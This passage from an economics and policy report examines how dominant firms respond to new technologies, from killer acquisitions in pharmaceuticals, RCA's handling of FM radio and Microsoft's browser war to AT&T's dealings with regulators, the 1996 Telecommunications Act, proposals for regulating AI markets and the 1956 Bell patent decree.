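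The argument also depends on the patent being the only way into the market. If three start-ups each had a different technology, none would sell for less than the $50 million it could expect as the sole entrant. The monopolist would have to spend at least $150 million to protect profits of $130 million.

Research is also uncertain, and the firm that spends the most may not succeed. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, added this uncertainty and reached the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than its challenger. In the example, the technology is worth $30 million to the monopolist if the newcomer would certainly fail and $90 million if the newcomer would certainly succeed. If the newcomer has a 10% chance of success, the technology is worth $36 million to the monopolist, less than the $50 million it is worth to the newcomer. The monopolist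 has the stronger incentive only if it puts the newcomer's chance of success above one in three.

Gilbert accepts Reinganum's result, that a monopolist invests less than its challenger, for inventions that make the old technology obsolete and for some smaller ones. But when the old technology remains a close substitute, he finds plausible cases in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the challenger. So how much a monopolist invests depends on how good its old product still is and how seriously its managers take the threat.

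### Buying a technology in order to shelve it

A monopolist that buys a new technology does not have to use it. The table continues the example under the assumption that the new product still needs development and that the development is certain to succeed.

| Remaining development cost | Newcomer, if it stays independent | Monopolist, if it owns the technology |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Develops it and gains $30 million | Develops it and gains $10 million |
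| $40 million | Develops it and gains $10 million | Shelves it, since developing it would lose $10 million |
| $60 million | Abandons it | Abandons it |

When development costs $40 million, the monopolist has no use for the product but has good reason to buy it. Competition from an independent newcomer would cut the monopolist's profits from $100 million to $40 million, so the monopolist would pay up to $60 million to prevent it. The newcomer would accept anything above $10 million. If the sale goes through, customers lose both the new product and the lower prices that competition would have brought.

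In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) built a fuller version of this model and tested it on more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Drugs suit the test because researchers can follow a drug through development whoever owns it. The paper counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of condition in the same way.

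Drugs bought in overlapping purchases were 23.4% less likely to remain in active development than drugs bought by companies without an overlap. Before the purchases, the two groups had progressed at about the same rate. The drop came mainly in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent was far from expiring. The model predicts both patterns, because a buyer with many competitors or an expiring patent has less profit to protect.

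A buyer may have more innocent reasons to stop work on a drug, and Cunningham and colleagues tested several. The buyer might keep only the best of several projects, but the result also held for companies that had only one drug. It might have wanted the company's scientists, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive. The drugs were not already failing either, since development had not slowed before the sale.

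Acquisitions of drug companies whose products overlapped with the buyer's clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the FTC. Buyers in those below-threshold deals were especially likely to drop the acquired drugs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions, in which the buyer acquires a company to stop the development of a competing drug. They do not conclude that society loses overall, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start drug projects.

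One example is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The FTC accused Questcor of stifling a challenge to its monopoly.

The finding may not carry over well to software. In the model, killer acquisitions happen only when the buyer still has to spend money on development. A buyer of a finished app would usually rather run it than shelve it. Facebook kept Instagram running, for example. Customers then keep the product but may lose the benefit of competition between the two companies, and that loss is harder to detect than a cancelled drug trial.

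### Threats that the best customers do not want

The preceding arguments assume that managers recognize threats. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen explained why good managers often miss them. Established companies keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, until the products do more than most people need. A newcomer then offers something worse by the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or simpler. The established company's best customers don't want it, so ignoring it looks sensible. But the newcomer's product improves until it is good enough for those customers too.

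Christensen's main example was computer disk drives. The leading makers of 14-inch drives sold them to manufacturers of mainframe computers, who wanted as much storage as possible. The first 8-inch drives held far too little for a mainframe but suited minicomputers. As the capacity of 8-inch drives grew, they took over the mainframe market as well.

People now use "disruption" for almost any new technology that replaces an old one. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a review of the law professor Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, point out that Christensen meant only an attack from below by an inferior product. Wu's example of the word processor replacing the typewriter does not fit that meaning.

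Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that established disk drive makers were reluctant to innovate because they feared losing sales of their existing products, so the companies may not simply have overlooked the threat. The difference matters to regulators because a company that fails to see a threat will probably lose its position without their intervention, whereas a company that delays on purpose may also try to hold others back.

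### Western Union and the telephone

In 1877 Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, could have bought all of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. Its president declined because he did not think the telephone was a serious challenge to the telegraph, according to Aronson's (2011) review of Tim Wu's *The Master Switch*. Early telephones worked only over short distances and left no written record, so they were a poor substitute for the telegraph service Western Union's business customers bought. Decades later, two telephone companies still reported that 97% or more of their calls were local.

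Western Union soon changed its mind. It started its own telephone business, using designs by Elisha Gray and Thomas Edison, and later offered Bell's company $25 million, 250 times the original price. Bell's company refused and sued for patent infringement. At the same time, the financier Jay Gould was attacking Western Union's telegraph business. Western Union settled the patent case in 1879 and left the telephone business. In 1909 Bell's successor bought control of Western Union.

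The preemption model predicts that Western Union would have bought the telephone patents, since a telegraph monopoly had the most to lose from them. But in 1877 its president thought the threat too small to justify even a low price. By the time of the larger offer, the patents' owners probably expected the telephone to become a bigger business than the telegraph, in which case the incumbent no longer has a bidding advantage. Because of the patents, Western Union also could not safely copy the telephone.

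### RCA, FM radio and television

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) sold radio sets and owned the broadcasting network NBC. Its head, David Sarnoff, had built the business on AM radio. FM, a different way of carrying sound on radio waves, emerged in the 1930s and had much less static than AM. It required new receivers and used different frequencies, which had room for new stations.

RCA had little to gain from FM. Advertisers paid broadcasters based on audience size, and clearer sound would have added few listeners to an audience that already had AM. But new FM stations could have taken listeners away.

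In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu describes how Sarnoff and the rest of the AM industry quietly campaigned to keep FM unimportant. In his account, they misled the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, into helping them delay FM until after the Second World War. In 1945 the FCC moved FM to new frequencies, which made existing FM sets useless. After the war, FM stations owned by AM broadcasters had to carry the same programs as the AM stations, so listeners had little reason to buy an FM set. FM did not become an important medium until the 1970s.

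RCA's responsibility for the delay is hard to measure. Aronson reports that Wu dates the delay from 1926 to 1946, but FM did not exist for most of the first decade, and the war stopped civilian radio production for several years. The case against RCA is strongest for the late 1930s and for the rules the FCC adopted after the war.

Decherney and colleagues object that Sarnoff was never a monopolist, because NBC faced strong competition from CBS and Mutual. CBS used government pressure to make AT&T open its long-distance lines to networks other than NBC. But CBS and Mutual were also AM networks, and Wu says that the AM industry acted together. In the model of killer acquisitions, competition among established companies reduces each one's motive to buy out a newcomer, since each would bear only part of the damage the newcomer causes. But a single regulation can protect all of them, and they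 can share the cost of lobbying for it. Competition among companies that use the old technology may therefore do little to protect a new one.

RCA treated television differently from FM. Sarnoff wanted it, but under RCA's control. He called television experimental and persuaded the FCC to do the same, and commercial broadcasting did not begin until the 1940s. RCA presented its own system at the 1939 World's Fair in New York and had to pay Philo Farnsworth, one of television's inventors, to use his patent. Television offered RCA a new kind of set to sell and a new kind of advertising, so it added far more to profits than FM could.

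Decherney and colleagues doubt that Sarnoff caused most of the delay in television's adoption, since the Depression and World War II would have slowed television anyway. Britain had no equivalent of Sarnoff, yet its manufacturers sold only about 20,000 sets before the war. The comparison has limits, because regular British broadcasts began only in 1936.

### Microsoft and the browser

Netscape released its Navigator web browser in December 1994, and within four months three-quarters of internet users had it. Microsoft did not at first consider it a serious threat, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). In May 1995 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, changed course with a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave."

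Microsoft feared that browsers would weaken demand for its operating system, Windows. Software that ran inside a browser would work on any computer, so people would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft could therefore afford to lose money on a browser. "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free," Gates said. Netscape needed the revenue from its browser to pay for developing it.

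Early versions of Microsoft's Internet Explorer were poor, but the third version, released in 1996, was nearly as good as Netscape's browser. Microsoft included Internet Explorer free with Windows, gave it away even to Macintosh and Unix users, and restricted Netscape's access to distributors. Netscape's business collapsed, and in November 1998 the internet provider AOL agreed to buy the company. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned a lower court's order to break the company up.

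Some of what Microsoft did was ordinary competition. It built a better browser and gave it away, which helped customers, at least at first. The contracts that kept Netscape away from computer makers and internet providers did not help customers, because they limited Netscape's reach even among people who might have preferred it.

Microsoft's behavior after it won the browser market supports Arrow's argument. It released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and no major new version until 2006, two years after the rival browser Firefox appeared. Google released Chrome in 2008, and it had overtaken Internet Explorer by about 2012. Microsoft's lead in browsers thus lasted more than a decade, and Google, which ended it, was already dominant in search.

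Chan and colleagues, who work for an economic consulting firm, write that ChatGPT surprised Google much as Netscape had surprised Microsoft. But they think one company is less likely to take the whole AI market, because many people use several AI products, whereas most used a single browser, and because skilled staff can take what they know to a competitor. Giving AI away, as Microsoft did with its browser, would also cost far more because AI is expensive to serve, so only companies with their own data centers or profits from other products could afford to try.

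### Wu's "Kronos effect"

Wu uses the name "Kronos effect" for a dominant company's efforts "to consume its potential successors in their infancy." The name comes from the Titan in Greek myth who swallowed his children because he had heard that one of them would overthrow him. The effect is part of a larger pattern that Wu calls the Cycle. A new communications technology begins as an open field for amateurs and small companies. Then one company or a cartel takes control, often with the government's help, until another new technology opens the field again.

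Wu concludes that neither markets nor ordinary regulation will break the pattern. His remedy is a "Separations Principle," under which different companies would create information, own the networks that carry it, and control the devices or places where people get it. The government would also have to avoid favoring any of them. Narechania and Sitaraman's plan to separate cloud computing from AI models is based on a similar idea.

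RCA's treatment of FM radio is the best evidence for Wu's Kronos effect. Western Union is a poor example because it turned down the chance to buy Bell's telephone patents. Microsoft's campaign against Netscape fits Wu's definition well, though Aronson notes that the book gives Microsoft's battles only passing attention.

Decherney and colleagues argue that Wu had to leave out much of the history to make it fit his Cycle. In film, for example, Edison's company and other leading firms formed the Edison Trust in 1909, pooling their patents to control the American market. The Trust sued one independent producer, Carl Laemmle, 289 times in three years. The independents still won, partly because they offered feature-length films and movie stars while the Trust resisted both, and the Trust lasted only six years. The winners then formed the Hollywood studios and closed the industry again, which fits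 the Cycle. But Wu's chapters on film include no case of an established company absorbing a new technology.

Other cases ran counter to Wu's theory. AOL, then the largest provider of dial-up internet access, merged with Time Warner, which owned cable lines and a large film library. The combined company's shareholders lost about $200 billion, though many people had expected it to dominate the internet. Cable television also became less integrated. Companies that owned cable systems had a stake in half of all cable channels in 1990, but in only 6% by 2009.

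Decherney and colleagues also question whether ambitious executives cause these changes. The economist George Stigler thought young industries are integrated because nobody yet sells the parts and services they need. As the market grows, specialists appear and companies stop doing everything themselves. If Stigler is right, a company that owns several layers of a young industry may do so only because it had no suppliers.

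The choice of cases is the most serious problem. A regulator wants to know how often dominant companies suppress new technologies, and a collection of memorable examples cannot show that because it leaves out the many technologies that incumbents ignored, adopted or failed to stop. The study of killer acquisitions is better evidence because it covers thousands of drug projects, successful or not. It found that about one in sixteen acquisitions in that industry was a killer acquisition.

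Suppression can be a large problem even if it is rare, because a single technology such as FM can matter more than dozens of minor ones. The historical record can also understate suppression, because historians may never have noticed an invention that a company buried completely.

The critics also select their examples. Like Barnett, they cited the rapid turnover of leading technology companies as a reason not to worry about lasting dominance. Of the companies they named in 2011, Intel has since lost its position, but Google, Microsoft and Meta are still among the largest in the industry.

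Wu sometimes calls the Cycle inevitable and sometimes admits exceptions. Decherney and colleagues are right that this inconsistency weakens the case for a sweeping remedy, which depends on the pattern repeating. Their objections do less to weaken a narrower claim. When a dominant company recognizes a threat and controls something the newcomer needs, such as a distribution channel, it has a strong reason to use that control against the newcomer, as RCA and Microsoft both did.

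### Five responses and when to expect them

| Response | Conditions that favor it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The new product looks inferior, the best customers do not want it, and managers think the threat unlikely | Western Union in 1877 |
| Suppress | The new product would replace old profits without adding much, and the incumbent can influence a regulator or block the newcomer's route to customers | RCA and FM radio |
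| Buy | One owner controls the technology, few alternatives exist, and regulators are unlikely to examine the deal | Questcor and Synacthen |
| Copy | Patents are weak or easy to avoid, and the incumbent already reaches most customers | Microsoft and the browser |
| Adopt | The new product would add much more profit than it replaces, or the old product is losing its value anyway | RCA and television |

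Companies often combine these responses or move from one to another. Western Union ignored the telephone, then copied it, then tried to buy it. Microsoft ignored the browser, then copied it while restricting Netscape's distribution. Microsoft recognized the danger within about five months of Navigator's release, and it controlled the operating system through which most people would get a browser. Western Union also reacted fairly quickly, but Bell's company had the patents, and Western Union had no comparable hold over the people who wanted telephones.

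## How network incumbents have dealt with regulators

Bell's company used its patents to keep Western Union out of the telephone business. After the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of new local companies, known as the independents, began to compete with it. Over the next century, its successor, AT&T, instead got much of its protection from competition through its dealings with government.

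### Accepting regulation in exchange for security

Independent telephone companies started in the small towns and farming areas that Bell had ignored, then moved into the cities it served. According to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai* (2013), AT&T's market share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, and its return on investment fell from 46% to 8%. In 1907 J.P. Morgan's banking group took control of AT&T and made Theodore Vail its president.

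Vail stopped trying to outbuild the independents and bought them instead. When an independent refused to sell, he offered to withdraw AT&T from its territory and connect it to the long-distance network if it promised not to expand. Vail also dropped AT&T's long-standing opposition to price regulation. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), the company accepted regulation to make up for the price competition that its purchases were ending.

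In 1913 the Justice Department, which had recently broken up Standard Oil, sued AT&T under the Sherman Act. On December 1 the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, reported that the Post Office was studying whether to take over the telephone and telegraph systems. On December 19 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, settled the lawsuit by sending the attorney general a letter of promises that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

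In the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T agreed to sell its stake in Western Union, which was roughly 30% according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. It also promised to stop buying independent phone companies that competed with it and to let the others connect to its long-distance lines. But it kept every company it had already bought. Connected independents had to send their long-distance calls over AT&T's lines wherever those lines ran, which Pai thinks discouraged them from building a rival network. AT&T did not have to give its own customers access to the independents' customers in return.

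In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson called AT&T's offer "very gratifying", while the independent telephone companies called it "a gift from Santa Claus Bell." The next day, a congressman introduced a resolution on nationalizing the telephones, but Burleson was reluctant to press the idea after meeting Wilson that week.

The table shows how many telephones AT&T gained and lost by trading local systems with other companies. The figures come from *Monopoly Asserted*, part of the online History of Computer Communications.

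| Year | Telephones bought (thousands) | Telephones sold (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 136 | 43 |
| 1913 | 19 | 17 |
| 1914–16, yearly average | 30 | 11 |
| 1917 | 132 | 10 |
| 1918 | 104 | 112 |
| 1919 | 57 | 70 |
| 1920 | 41 | 8 |
| 1921 | 157 | 44 |

Pai argues that the Kingsbury Commitment protected competitors without preserving competition, because AT&T and the independents went on to divide up territory. Janson and Yoo think the commitment worked for about three years, since AT&T's purchases of independents stayed low through 1916. But purchases fell most steeply in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote his letter. AT&T had agreed in 1912 to postpone pending purchases until after the presidential election, so the threat of prosecution may have restrained it as much as the promise did.

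The independents helped to end the restraint. By 1915 most of the easy territory had telephones, and many independents preferred selling out to fighting Bell for customers. They proposed that AT&T could buy a competitor if it gave up as many telephones elsewhere, and the Justice Department accepted this in 1917. AT&T's sales matched its purchases only in 1918 and 1919. The federal government ran the telephone system as a war measure from August 1918 to August 1919, and Burleson, who disliked competing systems, approved 34 mergers, according to Decherney and colleagues. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of 274 proposed mergers.

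Vail justified all this by saying the country needed a single telephone system. Janson and Yoo doubt that one system was cheaper. In 1916 larger telephone companies spent more per telephone than smaller ones, partly because an operator could reach only about 10,000 lines and a growing city needed expensive cables between its switchboards. But the larger companies also served larger cities, so the figures do not show that two companies could have served the same city more cheaply than one.

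### Appealing to national security

In January 1949 the government sued AT&T again, this time over telephone equipment. AT&T's local companies bought nearly everything from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the market. The Justice Department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents.

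Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, use congressional records to describe how the Defense Department helped AT&T avoid a breakup. In early 1952, during the Korean War, AT&T got the antitrust case against it frozen with the department's support. After Eisenhower took office in January 1953, AT&T lobbied for dismissal, arguing that it was too important to national defense to split up. The attorney general, Herbert Brownell, asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause "no real injury."

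AT&T submitted a list of proposed concessions in June 1954. The only major one was to license its patents for reasonable royalties. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation." In December 1955 the Justice Department said it was ready to settle along the general lines AT&T had suggested, and they signed a consent decree in January 1956.

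Investors seem to have expected the settlement. In early 1954 AT&T's shares rose about 11% more than market movements would explain. The sharpest increase was in March, when company managers and Brownell discussed how to resolve the case.

The decree was still tougher than AT&T's proposal. AT&T had to stay out of other businesses and license its existing patents free of charge. The free licensing increased innovation outside the telephone industry. Stanley Barnes, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that confining AT&T to a regulated industry would prevent excessive prices. A House subcommittee disagreed in 1959 and called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained AT&T's exclusive supplier.

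The Defense Department's concern had some basis. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, and the company also ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. But the government's plan would have left Bell Labs with AT&T. The security argument was stronger for Western Electric's factories, which also made military equipment. AT&T had an economic argument too, since *History of Computer Communications* reports that California's regulator had found Western Electric's prices 45% below the average of independent manufacturers. The lower prices could reflect efficiency, or the large volume guaranteed by a customer that bought from nobody else.

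AT&T's allies used the security argument again in 1981, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop a later lawsuit. William Baxter, who then ran the antitrust division, refused, and AT&T agreed in January 1982 to the breakup that took effect in 1984. The military still depended heavily on AT&T, so the argument's earlier success probably had a lot to do with who was in charge of the case.

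### Complying in form

For decades AT&T did not let customers attach anything to its telephones that it had not supplied. It forbade even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the conversation. The device contained no electronics, and its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921.

The maker of the Hush-a-Phone cup complained in December 1948 to the FCC, which regulated telephone companies. The FCC took seven years to dismiss the complaint, including four years after the final oral argument. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network but made the speaker harder to hear. In November 1956 an appeals court reversed the decision. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, Judge Bazelon (1956) pointed out that customers could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. He held that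 they were entitled to use their telephones in ways that benefited them without harming the public.

Bazelon also noted that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. Delay therefore helped AT&T even if the FCC eventually ruled against it.

AT&T revised its rules in 1957 but still banned most outside equipment, including the Carterfone, which connected a telephone to a two-way radio so that workers in an oil field, for example, could take calls. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that they could face penalties for using it. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban but said AT&T could still prohibit devices that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest.

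In November 1968, according to *History of Computer Communications*, AT&T filed new rules that let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. Customers paid monthly rent for the device unless they used AT&T's own telephones. The FCC let the rules take effect in January 1969 without a formal investigation.

The government used the protective device as evidence in the lawsuit that led to AT&T's breakup. Judge Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.*, summarized testimony that the device was unnecessary, expensive and often late, and that it made customers worry that competitors' products were unsafe. AT&T could instead have certified equipment that met technical standards. According to the evidence, it concluded within about five years that certification was feasible but opposed it to protect its revenue. Around 1972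 it decided to keep withholding support for certification to "buy time" while it prepared for competition.

Greene found this evidence credible, but he was ruling on AT&T's request to dismiss the case before AT&T had presented its defense. Some witnesses had made concessions under cross-examination, and some competitors may have failed because of their own defective products or bad management. The case was settled before he reached a verdict. AT&T's stated fear was reasonable in principle, because faulty equipment can interfere with other people's calls. But Greene wrote that, on the evidence so far, AT&T had never found data showing that its protective device was needed to prevent such harm.

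### Why a capped price can lead to sabotage

The rented device made competitors' telephones more expensive and less reliable without changing the price of a telephone line. Economists call this sabotage, when a company worsens its competitors' access to something they need by means other than price. It can be profitable when a regulator limits the price of access and the company also sells to the final customer.

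Suppose a local telephone company sells service for $30 a month. Each line costs $10 a month to maintain and the company has $8 of other costs, so it earns $12 a month on each customer. A competitor rents 100,000 of the company's lines to serve its own customers. The telephone company then lets repairs on those lines fall behind, and 40,000 of the competitor's customers leave. Of these, 30,000 return to the telephone company and the rest use only mobile phones.

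| Monthly rent per line | Profit lost on rented lines | Profit from returning customers | Result of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12, set by a regulator | $80,000 | $360,000 | gains $280,000 a month |
| $22, chosen by the company | $480,000 | $360,000 | loses $120,000 a month |

At a rent of $22, the company earns $12 from a competitor's customer, the same as from its own, so it has no reason to drive the competitor away. This is the Chicago school argument that a monopolist can collect its profit only once, which Barnett applied to Microsoft and OpenAI. A price cap changes the result because the company can no longer collect that profit on the line, so it tries to collect it from customers instead.

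At the capped rent, the company earns $2 on each line it rents to a competitor and $12 on each of its own customers. Sabotaging the competitor's service is therefore profitable if more than one in six of the customers who leave the competitor switch to the company. A higher rent would reduce this incentive but make it harder for competitors to enter. If the company could not sell to final customers, sabotage would only lose it rent, which is an argument for separation.

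In the 1990s, Nicholas Economides and other economists developed the theory that an incumbent can profit by sabotaging the service of competitors that rent its lines. Others soon found exceptions. Sabotage may not be profitable if few customers would return to the incumbent, for instance because the competitor's service is very different, or if the competitor is so efficient that it brings in many new customers, each of whom needs a rented line. The risk of fines can also deter sabotage, but regulators often cannot tell whether bad service is deliberate.

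### Leasing lines to competitors after 1996

The breakup of AT&T created seven regional companies that still had near-monopolies on local calls. The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 tried to open those markets to competition. It required the regional companies and other local incumbents to connect their networks to those of new entrants, sell entrants service at wholesale prices, and lease them individual parts of the network, such as the wire into a customer's home or the switch that directs calls. In return, a regional company could sell long-distance service to its local customers once it had shown that its local market was open.

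The FCC decided which parts of their networks the companies had to lease. It also told state regulators to base the rent on the cost of an efficient modern network, which was often less than the companies had spent on their existing ones. The companies challenged both rules in lawsuits that lasted eight years.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Federal appeals court in St. Louis | The FCC may not set the pricing method |
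| January 1999 | Supreme Court | It may, but it must reconsider which parts to include |
| July 2000 | Federal appeals court in St. Louis | The pricing formula is unlawful |
| May 2002 | Supreme Court | The formula is lawful |
| May 2002 | Federal appeals court in Washington | The FCC's second list of parts is unlawful |
| March 2004 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Much of its third list is unlawful |

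The local telephone companies lost the dispute over prices but won most of the dispute over what they had to lease. In December 2004 the FCC stopped requiring them to lease the switches that entrants used to serve homes. Until then, an entrant could lease every part it needed and offer service without building a network.

Entrants also complained about bad service. In late 1999, around the time the FCC approved its entry into long-distance service in New York, Bell Atlantic (soon to become Verizon) left many competitors' orders there unfilled. It paid $3 million to the federal government and $10 million to the competitors, small sums for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The cause may have been a faulty ordering system, but the sabotage theory predicts that the company would not have hurried to fix it.

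A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of Verizon's competitors sued Verizon under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in 2004 and, in the same ruling, declined to adopt the essential facilities doctrine. It held that Verizon's duty to share its network came from the 1996 Telecommunications Act, not from antitrust law. It also reasoned that a court was unlikely to add much where regulators were already supervising the company.

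By mid-2004 entrants served about 18% of the country's telephone lines, roughly half of them by leasing the complete set of parts. This leasing business shrank quickly once the rules changed. AT&T, then a long-distance company and one of the largest entrants into local service, stopped seeking new household customers in July 2004. The next year it sold itself to SBC, one of the seven regional companies, which took the AT&T name. Verizon bought MCI, another large long-distance company and entrant, in early 2006. Several entrants that leased lines to sell fast internet access had already gone bankrupt in 2001.

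Wu blames the local companies, saying they used litigation to nullify the law while they rebuilt the old Bell monopoly through mergers. Decherney and colleagues reply that the new AT&T could sell local service in only about half the country and faced much more competition than the old one. By the end of 2008 there were 277 million mobile subscribers, more than twice the number of wired lines, and about 29 million households made calls over internet connections. But AT&T and Verizon were also the two largest mobile companies, so some of the competition came from the owners of the wired lines.

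The lawsuits probably did the most damage to entrants that relied on leasing, since they could not know what they would be able to lease a year later. But many entrants had borrowed heavily during the technology boom and failed when lending dried up in 2001. Some economists think the low rents discouraged both incumbents and entrants from building networks. Pai points out that by 2013 few households used the kinds of competitors that the 1996 Act had created by requiring companies to share their networks. The competition that lasted came mainly from mobile and cable companies, which already had their own connections to customers.

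### Who benefits from regulation

In 1971 Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for its own benefit. Established companies may want the government to keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products or stop price cuts. Each company has a lot at stake, so it pays for lobbyists and campaigns. A customer has little reason to find out about a rule that costs them a few dollars a year, let alone fight it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulator serves the industry it supervises.

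Pai calls the Kingsbury Commitment "regulatory-capture in action", since AT&T wrote the terms and understood the business better than the officials who accepted them. Later events are clearer evidence of capture. Congress removed the limits on telephone mergers at the independents' request, and the commission that reviewed mergers rarely refused one. The FCC sided with AT&T against the Hush-A-Phone. According to Decherney and colleagues, it also backed AT&T in the 1970s when MCI wanted to compete for long-distance calls, and courts overturned its decisions in 1977 and 1978.

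But the same FCC opened the market for telephone equipment. In 1972 it began to consider certification, the alternative that AT&T had rejected. According to History of Computer Communications, the FCC decided in October 1975 that customers could directly connect equipment that met its technical standards, which filled 112 pages. Only unregistered equipment still required AT&T's protective device.

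AT&T and many state regulators opposed the FCC's decision to let customers connect equipment from any manufacturer that met its standards. The states feared that lost equipment revenue would raise the price of basic service, and they challenged the FCC in court. In 1976 AT&T backed a bill in Congress that would have given the states control over equipment and declared long-distance service a natural monopoly. The bill did not pass, and a federal appeals court upheld the FCC in 1977. Customers could then buy telephones, answering machines and computer modems from other manufacturers.

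Stigler's theory can explain part of this. Computer makers and large corporate customers wanted to connect their own equipment, and they were organized enough to make their case at the FCC. So a regulator may open a market when the incumbent's opponents also have money and lawyers. The FCC had also seen computers and telephones beginning to merge, and it started studying the consequences in 1966. The theory explains airline deregulation less well. Household travelers were not well organized, yet Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, with Senator Ted Kennedy and his aide Stephen Breyer leading the effort.

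### What Wheeler takes from 1996

In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), former FCC chair Wheeler uses the 1996 Telecommunications Act as a model for regulating AI. Congress could not predict which technology would win, so it regulated how the owners of bottlenecks treated competitors. Wheeler wants lawmakers to do the same with chips, cloud computing and models. He expects models to become interchangeable and less profitable, which would push developers into applications, as falling long-distance prices pushed AT&T into local service.

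Wheeler would first require access to computing power and models on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, with exceptions for national security and safety. He would also limit how much companies can favor their own products through default settings and bundles. Safety audits, consumer protection and antitrust enforcement would come next, because he thinks regulators need to see systems before they can audit them. An independent expert agency would run both stages and adapt the rules as technology changed.

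Wheeler admits that "scale won" after 1996 and that much of the old AT&T came back together, and concludes that competition policy requires constant vigilance. He mentions the FCC's more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under the Act, but not the eight years of litigation over its leasing rules or what became of the entrants that relied on them. A similar AI law would probably face similar litigation, and start-ups that depended on access to a model would have to raise money without knowing whether the access rules would be upheld.

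He also does not discuss sabotage. His proposal does not clearly cap prices, so developers would have less reason to worsen access than the telephone companies did. But without a cap, a developer could charge everyone the same price and still set it too high for competing applications to make a profit. If the agency then limited prices, developers would have the same incentive to worsen access that the telephone companies had.

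## What compulsory licensing and data sharing have achieved

A competitor that licenses a patent can use the invention without the owner's help, so the owner has fewer ways to sabotage it than if the competitor leased a telephone line that the owner had to keep working. The 1956 decree against AT&T is the best test of what licensing can achieve, because it opened the patents of AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as Bell, to other companies but left Bell's telephone monopoly in place.

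### The Bell patents

The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, about 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the United States. Until then, each company had to negotiate its own license, and Bell usually charged 1% to 6% of the licensee's net sales. About 58% of the patents were mainly useful in industries where Bell did not compete, such as computers and industrial machinery, and the rest were mainly useful for telephones and telegraphs. Bell Labs had invented so much outside Bell's own business because it did basic science and military research.

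Watzinger and colleagues measured how much inventors built on these patents by counting the later patents that cited them. Anyone who patented an improvement still had to cite the Bell patent behind it, even after the license became free. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents granted before the government sued in 1949, so that Bell could not have chosen them with the lawsuit in mind. The sample had 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

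Citations to the two groups were almost equal from 1949 to 1954. In 1955, when companies could already expect a settlement, the Bell patents began to receive more. The gap closed in 1960, when the average patent in the group expired.

| Who cited the Bell patents | Change because of the decree, 1955–60 |
|---|---|
| All outside companies and inventors | up 17% |
| Start-ups and individual inventors | up 32% |
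| Large, older companies | up about 6% |
| General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already shared patents with Bell | no measurable change |

Start-ups gained most, probably because they had found it hardest to get a license. Unlike large companies, they had no patents of their own to offer Bell in exchange.

A 17% increase amounts to one extra citation a year for every fifty patents, or about 940 over six years if the increase was the same for all 7,820 patents. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the extra inventions were worth $5.7 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of them without the decree.

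The result for General Electric and the others makes it unlikely that Bell's patents just happened to lie in fields that were about to boom. It does not rule out the possibility that some inventors avoided citing Bell while Bell could still charge them, and cited it openly afterward. But more open citing would not explain why the number of new patents also grew 25% more in the affected fields than in similar ones over the first five years.

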